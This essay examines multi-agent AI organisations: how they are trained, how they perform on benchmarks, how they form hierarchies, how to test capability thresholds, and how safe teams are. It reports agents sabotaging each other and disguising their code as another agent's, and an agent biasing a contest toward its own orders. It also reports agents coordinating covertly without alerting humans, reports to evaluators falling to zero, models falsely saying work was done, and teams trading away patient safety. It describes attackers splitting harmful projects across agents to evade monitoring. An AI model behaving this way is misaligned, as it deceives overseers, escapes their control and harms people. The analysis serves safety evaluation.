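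The whole organisation receives a single reward. The model attempts each task 16 times, and training reinforces everything that every agent wrote in the attempts that did better than average. Suppose the average attempt at writing a program passes 50 tests and one attempt passes 70. Training then makes all the text from that attempt a little more likely, even the messages of a specialist agent that contributed nothing. Those useless messages will also appear in attempts that fail, so over many attempts only the useful habits should become more common. The signal is noisy, so Zarov and colleagues needed large batches of attempts to train the model.

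A shared reward by itself gives agents no reason to work in parallel, because one slow agent can earn as much as a fast team. Zarov and colleagues therefore set a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and counted only the reward the organisation had earned by then. They favoured tasks with a meaningful score for partial progress, such as the share of tests a program passes or the profit from trading. If one agent can pass 100 tests before the deadline and a team can pass 150 despite time spent in meetings, the training favours the team.

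The researchers set a maximum number of specialists for each attempt and penalised the chief for hiring fewer, so the chief didn't freely choose the size of its team. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to run a team than that it can tell when one is worth having.

### What the training achieved

Training covered 147 kinds of task. The average score across 16 other benchmarks and four sizes of organisation rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. One of those sizes was a single agent, so part of the rise may come from better individual work.

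Comparing the trained model with and without hires shows more directly what the organisation adds. With up to eight hires, it beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average over all 16 was 3.6 points higher. The table shows six of the benchmarks, along with two ways to use extra computation without coordination. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked separately and a ninth copy picked one of their answers.

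| Benchmark | One agent | Chief and up to eight hires | One agent, same number of tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (web search) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
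| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks (software) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

Most of the organisation's gain comes from using more tokens. On the proofs, a single agent that thought for longer did almost exactly as well. On the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, a single agent that thought for longer achieved about four fifths of the combined gain. The eight separate agents also came within a point of the organisation on average. They did better than the organisation in web search, where a right answer is easy to recognise, and much worse on professional work, which benefits more from dividing the task.

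The organisation's main advantage was speed. It reached similar scores about three times as fast as one agent thinking for longer, and nearly twice as fast as the eight separate agents. A proof took it 48 minutes on average, compared with 132 for the single agent. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times by assuming that each agent writes 50 tokens a second, and left out delays from busy servers. Actual times would vary, but a single agent would still have to write all its tokens one after another, which is why it is slower.

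Organisations did not improve coding overall. Eight hires lowered the score on command-line jobs by 6.7 points. Two hires raised the SWE-Bench Pro score to 35.3%, but the scores are consistent with a set of 51 tasks, which would make that gain four tasks. Zarov and colleagues cite OpenAI's advice against using subagents when they would often have to change the same data. They also note that Carlini's sixteen copies of Claude gained little from working in parallel once they all hit the same fault in the compiler.

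The same harness made two other models worse. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super from the same base model as Avalon-M1-Mini, but without Zarov and colleagues' method. As an organisation of up to eight hires, it did worse than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average fell by 2.7 points. Inkling Small, a larger model, also did worse on 12, and its average fell by 5.2 points. This is the best evidence that training taught Avalon-M1-Mini something about working in a group, although the harness may just have been unfamiliar to the other models. Zarov and colleagues could not afford to train a single agent on the same tasks, so a single agent trained with the same effort might have done even better.

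Organisations also take time to get started. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, the single agent led at first while the organisations hired and planned. Organisations with up to two or four hires overtook it after about 24 minutes but finished only 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead. Those with up to eight finished slightly behind.

### Hierarchies and peer review

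Early in training, every specialist usually reported to the chief. Later, the chief increasingly appointed lead engineers, whose share of hires in software-building tasks rose from about 1% to 11%. These leads did more building than managing, and used tools to produce work twice as often as other specialists. Coordination made up 6.5% of their tool calls, compared with 31% for other specialists. In a project to write a chess program, the lead reported to the chief that 1,150 of 1,270 tests passed, sorted the failures into three groups, and said which teammates were working on them.

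This arrangement resembles Brooks's surgical team, and the chief's plans also moved toward it. The share of plans that gave each specialist a separate component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent built the program and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Peer review became more common too. The share of organisations in which at least one agent judged another's work and gave a verdict rose from 40% at the start of training to 67% by the end.

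Scores rose over the same period, but Zarov and colleagues don't know how much each of these changes contributed. The model also had a starting point for the hierarchy, because the harness provided the chief and the training data presumably included a great deal about human companies.

To estimate how much time a hierarchy saves, Zarov and colleagues assume that each link between two agents takes up a fraction c of both agents' time. If all n agents talk to each other, each of them has n − 1 links and spends this share of its time coordinating:

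c(n − 1)

A hierarchy has only n − 1 links altogether. Each takes up time for two agents, so the average share is

2c(n − 1)/n

With two agents, both formulas give c as the share of working time spent on coordination. With nine, the first gives 8c and the second about 1.8c. Organisations with a chief and one specialist spent 12% of their working time on coordination. If c is 12%, the formulas predict 96% and 21% for a chief with eight specialists. The measured share was 30%, which is closer to the second formula's prediction for a hierarchy. Zarov and colleagues reached the same conclusion by fitting both formulas to organisations of all sizes.

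Attempts with very little or a great deal of coordination scored below average. Large teams did best when they spent 15% to 20% of their time on coordination. Teams with eight specialists spent 30%, so the largest teams may still have been coordinating too much.

Each extra specialist also added less code than the one before. The amount of code grew roughly as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so doubling the specialists produced about a third more code. In open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, so doubling them produced 58% more. The difference suggests that large groups are more useful when there are many possible approaches, although more code isn't necessarily better code.

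Agents can also form a hierarchy during a single project, without any training for it. Zarov and colleagues describe an experiment from the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's published assessment of that model. A team of a hundred agents with only messaging tools wrote mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean, and about a dozen of them became sub-leaders between the lead agent and the rest. Agents running the same model formed no middle layer on a task that involved a knowledge base. The agents may have adapted their organisation to the task, but two tasks are too few to tell, and the middle layer may not have improved the proofs.

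The same assessment compared teams of one to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks, while Zarov and colleagues' own experiments stopped at nine agents. Larger teams scored higher, but each additional agent helped less.

### What agents do when their orders conflict

Agents that share one reward have an incentive to cooperate. Anthropic tested what happens when agents have incompatible orders. It gave three copies of a model four hours to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model.

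With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's programs, disabled accounts and disguised their own code as another agent's. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent winning by force or never settled.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. In some of them, one agent first locked the others out and then restored their access. Across the models, agents that made peace often apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. Asking for help was the right response, since only the people who gave the orders could say which language they wanted. It also means the agents stopped fighting without settling which language to use.

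In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict between their orders themselves, with a contest to see which version ran best. One agent, which had been ordered to write in Rust, looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up their orders, although the person who issued them had not agreed to a contest.

A team working for one client would rarely get such contradictory orders, but milder conflicts are common. The client may want the footbridge to be both lighter and stiffer, and the agents in charge of weight and vibration may each pursue their own target. Mythos 5's results are encouraging for cases like this, as long as the agents reach a decision that serves the client and don't merely agree to stop.

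Agents also have trouble sharing a limited resource when they can't talk to each other. In an Anthropic experiment, agents that had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. A forum where agents can agree on rules might prevent this, though Anthropic notes that the result depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

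Training agents to work as a team doesn't necessarily make them trust each other elsewhere. Zarov and colleagues had eight copies of Avalon-M1-Mini play a game in which each could take a small, certain payment or try for a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share that chose to cooperate fell from 98% to 56% over training. The agents more often expressed concern that the others would not cooperate, but they didn't talk more about self-interest.

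Sometimes agents coordinate when nobody wants them to. In Anthropic's pricing game, competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other coordinated without anyone planning it, and none of them alerted a human. Zarov and colleagues later based safety tests on this incident.

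Those tests suggest that teamwork training can make agents less open with people. No copy of Avalon-M1-Mini joined a simulated cyberattack, even under pressure from other agents. But the share of runs in which at least one copy reported the attack to the human evaluators fell from 77% early in training to zero by the end. Reports also became rare in a second test, about taking control away from a human committee. In a third, about a dangerous product, they fell and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the agents reported less because nothing in their training rewarded reporting, but they didn't test this.

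### What people still do

OpenAI and Anthropic both report that they still rely on people to set priorities and judge whether a result is worth having. OpenAI's researchers set the priorities in the Navier–Stokes project, and Anthropic concluded from its fantasy-game experiment that models still need human taste.

These two tasks are hard to teach with the methods Moonshot and General Reasoning used. Kimi K2.5 and Avalon-M1-Mini both learned from tasks with a set goal and a way to score the result, so neither had to decide what was worth doing. The scores can also be wrong. Zarov and colleagues found faults in nearly all the public collections of tasks they used, such as incomplete instructions and ways for agents to earn points without doing the work, and fixing these faults took a lot of effort. For tasks without a simple test, another model graded the results against a list of criteria,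 so the quality of the grading depended on the quality of the list.

A model could perhaps learn to set priorities if its reward depended on how whole projects turned out. Training would then need many finished projects, each with a reliable judgment of whether it had been worth doing. That judgment can be made within hours for a short programming task, but it may take years for a new line of research, and experts may still disagree, as they do about the value of the Navier–Stokes proof.

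## How a threshold test could measure a team of agents

People still set the priorities for groups of agents, but a developer needs to know how much of the remaining work a group can do. The tests Anthropic has described for its novel-weapons threshold measure only what people can do with a model or what one agent can do alone.

### Current tests

In June 2026, Anthropic described its tests of Claude Mythos 5 in the model's system card. In a red-teaming exercise, experts tried to get dangerous help from the model and rated how useful it was. In a chemistry trial, ten chemists with PhDs worked alone, seven with the model and three with only the internet. In a biology trial, five teams each had a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. All five teams apparently used the model, so there was no team without it for comparison.

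The strongest evidence that the model can replace a specialist came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, including two world leaders, and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

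Six pairs are too few to rank reliably, since generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. More importantly, no pair worked without the model, so the exercise doesn't show how much better the specialists would have done than the generalists without it.

In the automated tests, the model works by itself. In one test, it receives a set of RNA sequences with scores and has to design new sequences that score higher, without being told what the scores mean. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same test to 57 human specialists. The model made eight separate attempts, each with up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens.

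Anthropic compares the average of the eight attempts with the best human result. Mythos 5's average fell short of the best human design, but one of its attempts beat that design. The average therefore understates how much the model could help someone able to pick out the best attempt. In another version of the test, the model first read eight scored reports by an earlier model and tried to improve on them, which raised most of its results. This resembles one agent building on the work of others, but people chose the reports and supplied the scores.

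None of the weapons tests in the system card or in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) used a group of agents working together, although Anthropic compared AI's possible role in developing novel weapons to that of "a team of world-class human experts". The company can run such groups, as it did in its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5.

### The verdicts on novel weapons

In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not substantially help well-resourced groups with novel weapons. It called the risk low but uncertain. The model had beaten human scores on several automated biology tests, so Anthropic relied heavily on tests with people. Experts found the model useful for reading and brainstorming but rarely original. In one trial, PhD-level experts using the model made an average of 5.6 critical errors in a written protocol. Anthropic had required an average of at least 1.8 to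 rule out the danger.

In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold either, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Its evidence that the model might have crossed it came from the crop-disease exercise and from red-teamers who said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. Anthropic thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, so it added safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with advanced biology.

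Two weaknesses counted most against the model. It recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered new. It also had poor judgment and sometimes carried out a plan after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic added that it could not test the model's designs in a laboratory, that AI tends to do worse in real work than in tests, and that only users with a lot of expertise got the best results from the model.

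Some of these weaknesses might matter less in a group. Anthropic expects that a better harness could make the model invent fewer citations and forget fewer constraints during long sessions. A second agent that checks every citation would be one such improvement. An agent with the authority to stop a flawed plan might also help, if it is less willing than the first agent to continue with one. Lack of originality is harder to fix by adding copies of the same model. All five teams in the biology trial settled on the same general approach, even though each included two human experts. Anthropic's reasons therefore apply to a model that assists people, and a group of agents would need to be assessed separately.

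According to a summary on Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report again stopped short of saying that its models could replace the scarce expertise, and it rated the risk as low with substantial uncertainty. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries that the current threshold leaves out other ways a model could help.

### METR's review of the evidence on automated research

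Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers a whole research staff, so it comes closest to describing a team of agents. For the February report, Anthropic surveyed 16 technical employees about Opus 4.6. It asked whether the model, given better tools, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Nobody said yes. Employees said the model could not manage a vague task for a week and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

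METR reviewed this part of the report and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail in the questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

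The sample was small. If all 16 employees had answered no, and they were a random sample, up to about 17% of the technical staff could still have disagreed (0.83¹⁶ is about 5%). The question was also about only one junior employee. Copies of a model might do much of the staff's work as a group even if the model couldn't replace any single researcher, or they might be unable to work together even if it could. A survey about replacing individuals would miss both possibilities.

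For Mythos 5, Anthropic relied more on observation. It examined 886 everyday uses of the model and found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it wrongly reported work as done or checked. Some of these uses involved subagents. In one case, Mythos 5 repeated a subagent's claim that linked an alert to a new software release, although the alert had gone off more than three minutes before the release. The user noticed the mistake. Cases like this are useful evidence about teamwork, but they don't show how often groups of agents fail or what a human team would have missed. METR's testing of Mythos 5 supported Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold. By October, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company appeared to have crossed the part of the threshold about faster progress.

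The August report added a test called CoBench, which Mowshowitz describes as a collection of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The model has to find the cause of each one. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. An internal system called Model 2 had the highest score, 62.8%. Anthropic does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

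CoBench leaves out the problems that the earlier Mythos Preview solves reliably, so these scores understate the share of all such problems that the models can diagnose. But diagnosing separate problems is only part of a research team's work. An agent could score 85% without being able to decide which problems matter or combine its results with a colleague's.

### From computers to laboratories

The results from software and mathematics should apply best to cyberattacks, which are entirely digital. A developer can build a copy of a company's network, let a group of agents attack it, and observe nearly the whole task. In biology and chemistry, the results may apply to reading, design, data analysis and planning, but they provide little evidence about physical work that needs equipment and premises.

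Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people with this physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted a series of virology tasks, each working alone in 39 four-hour sessions. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

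The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show that AI had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they observed without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

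Participants with AI were ahead of those without it at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. More of them also grew cells successfully (69% compared with 55%), though this difference could be due to chance. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique rather than just describe it.

The trial provides even less evidence about expert teams. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while experts already have many of the practical skills the novices lacked. Most of the models date from the first half of 2025, and participants used them as assistants, not as agents that could plan a project. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory the researchers had already equipped. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

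Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that practical skill isn't a dependable barrier. They base this partly on the case of a Norwegian extremist who taught himself difficult chemistry. One success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, but the trial gives the argument some support. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, although this was thought to require skills learned from a mentor.

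### A trial with five arms

A trial of a team of agents needs a harmless project that, like the dangerous one, requires several kinds of expertise, has parts that depend on each other, and includes physical tests that take time. Designing a short footbridge would meet these requirements. Each team gets the same site and brief, and has twelve weeks to design a bridge and test a prototype. In week six the client asks for a heavier deck, so that the judges can see whether each team adjusts the foundations to support it.

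Agents can't build the prototype, so every team orders its physical work from the same crew of technicians. The crew builds exactly what the drawings specify and doesn't correct mistakes. Using a shared crew lets agents compete without human colleagues and keeps differences in manual skill out of the results. The trial therefore measures only whether agents can replace the people who design and manage a project.

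Five arms would each receive the project:

- ten engineers without AI
- ten engineers with one agent
- ten engineers with a hundred agents
- one engineer with a hundred agents
- a hundred agents alone

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Ten engineers with one agent, or without AI | The uplift from an ordinary assistant |
| Ten engineers with a hundred agents, or with one | What the extra agents and their computation add |
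| A hundred agents with ten engineers, or with one | What the other nine engineers still contribute |
| A hundred agents with one engineer, or alone | What the last person contributes, such as interpreting the brief and rejecting bad work |
| One engineer with a hundred agents, or ten engineers without AI | Whether agents can replace nine colleagues |
| A hundred agents alone, or ten engineers without AI | Whether agents can replace the whole team |

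For weapons, the most important comparison is between one engineer with a hundred agents and ten engineers without AI, because an attacker is already present and chooses the goal. The result will depend on the engineer's expertise. If she is the vibration specialist, the agents only have to replace her ordinary colleagues, but if she is a generalist, they also have to replace the specialist. Researchers should test both cases and report the results separately.

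The same project could test Anthropic's current weapons threshold if the team without AI kept its vibration specialist and the teams with agents had none.

A test of whether agents can replace a team of biologists would have to use a biology project, such as the crop-disease exercise with greenhouse experiments added. A good result in bridge design would not prove that they can.

### Setting the budgets

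Ten engineers who work forty hours a week for twelve weeks at $75 an hour earn $360,000. A test could set the agents' budget using the factor-of-five limit in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Under that limit, if a human staff costs $5 million a year, the agents can cost up to $25 million.

Under this rule, a model can cross the threshold just by becoming cheaper. Suppose agents need two million hours to do a year of the staff's work. At $22.50 an hour, the price in Anthropic's project of April 2026, they would cost $45 million, which is too much to qualify. At $12.50 an hour, they would cost $25 million and qualify, although they would be no more capable. The rule makes sense for a research company, but it fits a weapons threshold less well, because a weapons programme that can't recruit a specialist at any salary might pay far more than five times her wages.

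In the footbridge trial, five times the engineers' wages is $1.8 million, which buys 80,000 agent-hours at $22.50 each. A hundred agents could each work for 800 hours, or about 33 of the 84 days if they ran nonstop. All three arms with a hundred agents should have the same budget, so that differences between their results come from the people.

A single agent running for all 84 days would cost only about $45,000, so it could not spend as much as a hundred agents. Comparing one agent with a hundred therefore can't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra computation. Adding an arm with a hundred agents that don't communicate would help separate the two.

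Testers also have to count the hours that people spend on the harness. Testers should be free to improve the harness before the project starts, because a determined attacker would. After that, anyone who changes the agents' workflow, as Sumner did with Bun, is helping to coordinate the team, and if this happens in the arm without people, the agents are no longer working alone.

### Judges and sample size

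Technicians can determine part of the result by loading the prototype, measuring how far it sways and comparing its cost with the budget. Independent engineers then have to judge what these tests can't measure, such as whether the foundations would last fifty years. The engineers shouldn't know which arm produced a design, so every team should submit its work in a standard format that hides the style of an AI model. A copy of the tested model shouldn't be a judge, because it may share the agents' mistakes.

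The trial by Hong and colleagues is a good template for such a test. An independent statistician assigned the participants, and two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed them before anyone assessed them. The researchers also published their main outcome measure before the trial started and their analysis plan before they learned who had used AI. Few participants finished, but tracking intermediate steps still provided useful information, so judges of the bridges should record milestones too.

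Each finished project counts as only one result, however many people or agents worked on it. If the arms are scored on a continuous scale, the number of projects per arm needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two arms is roughly

n = 16 × (s/d)²

where d is the difference and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much projects within one arm vary. To detect a difference as large as s, the trial needs 16 projects per arm, or 80 in total. That means hiring 496 engineers for about $18 million and spending up to $87 million on agents. With three projects per arm, which is more affordable, the difference would have to be about three times s.

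Showing that agents are as good as people is harder still, because a trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one, as the laboratory trial was. The testers need to decide in advance how much worse the agents may be and still count as a replacement. If the limit is half of s and the agents are equally good, the trial needs about 50 projects per arm for an 80% chance of showing that they are within the limit.

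A developer could save money by testing the agents alone first, because no engineers would need to take part. If the agents' bridges keep collapsing, the developer can postpone the full trial, but should still test one engineer with a hundred agents. The developer could also shorten the project. A team of five would earn $30,000 for two weeks of work, and 16 projects per arm would cost less than $9 million in total with the same limit on agents. But a shorter project leaves less time for early mistakes to cause problems later, which is one of the main things the trial should measure.

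### How to word the threshold

A test of a group also needs a threshold that limits what the group may use, such as the number of copies, the budget or the output.

| Basis | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | A team can do the work with up to a hundred copies | Ten fast copies may do as much as a hundred slow ones |
| Compute budget | A team can do the work with $2 million of computation | Prices fall, and results depend on how well the harness spends the money |
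| Output | Agents do in a year what an expert team would do in a year | It is expensive to test, and the warning may come late |

The number of copies is the easiest limit to check but the least meaningful. A test limited to fifty copies would miss a danger that appears only with a hundred, and an operator can start another fifty in minutes. A budget is closer to the limit an attacker faces. Testers can also spend it on one agent, separate attempts or an organised group, and judge the model by whichever works best.

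Anthropic already uses output in its threshold for automated research. A doubling in the pace of AI progress can meet that threshold regardless of how many agents are involved or how they are organized. For weapons, waiting for the output to appear would defeat the threshold's purpose, so testers would have to measure output on a harmless project.

A combined wording would specify the people, the budget and the output. For example, a model could cross the threshold if one person with a relevant degree, using the model and up to $2 million of computation, can complete within a year a project that would otherwise need ten experts. This would prevent testers from reaching opposite verdicts just because one used a single assistant and the other used a hundred agents. They could still disagree about whether the harmless project used in the test was a fair substitute for the dangerous one.

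Better wording also won't help much if a developer doesn't follow it. Mowshowitz expects leading companies to change or get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger that the threshold misses. Wording that outsiders can test would at least make it easier to see when a company is using its own judgment instead of its published rule.

### Whether safe behaviour carries over to a team

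Developers also test whether a model behaves safely, and a result for one agent may not hold for a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single programming agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

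The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between saving money and catching more cases. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and the software had to treat at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so the lowest possible average cost was (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100, or $1,445 per patient.

Teams compromised safety more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a small gap on one task doesn't predict a small gap on another.

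Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents working on one part of the program often didn't test the whole. When they found a harmful result, they were more likely than a single agent to ignore it or treat it as somebody else's job. The effect may depend partly on how the team is organised, since the programmers in the basic team couldn't message each other.

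Letting the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable solution was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

These agents were trying to do legitimate work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a team is more willing to help with a weapon. But an attacker could divide a harmful project so that each agent sees only a harmless-looking part. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people combined two individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither could reliably complete alone. An attacker also has no reason to appoint a safety lead. A developer should therefore test its safeguards on a whole group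 of agents working for someone who wants to get around those safeguards, and check whether its monitoring can connect requests that look harmless individually.
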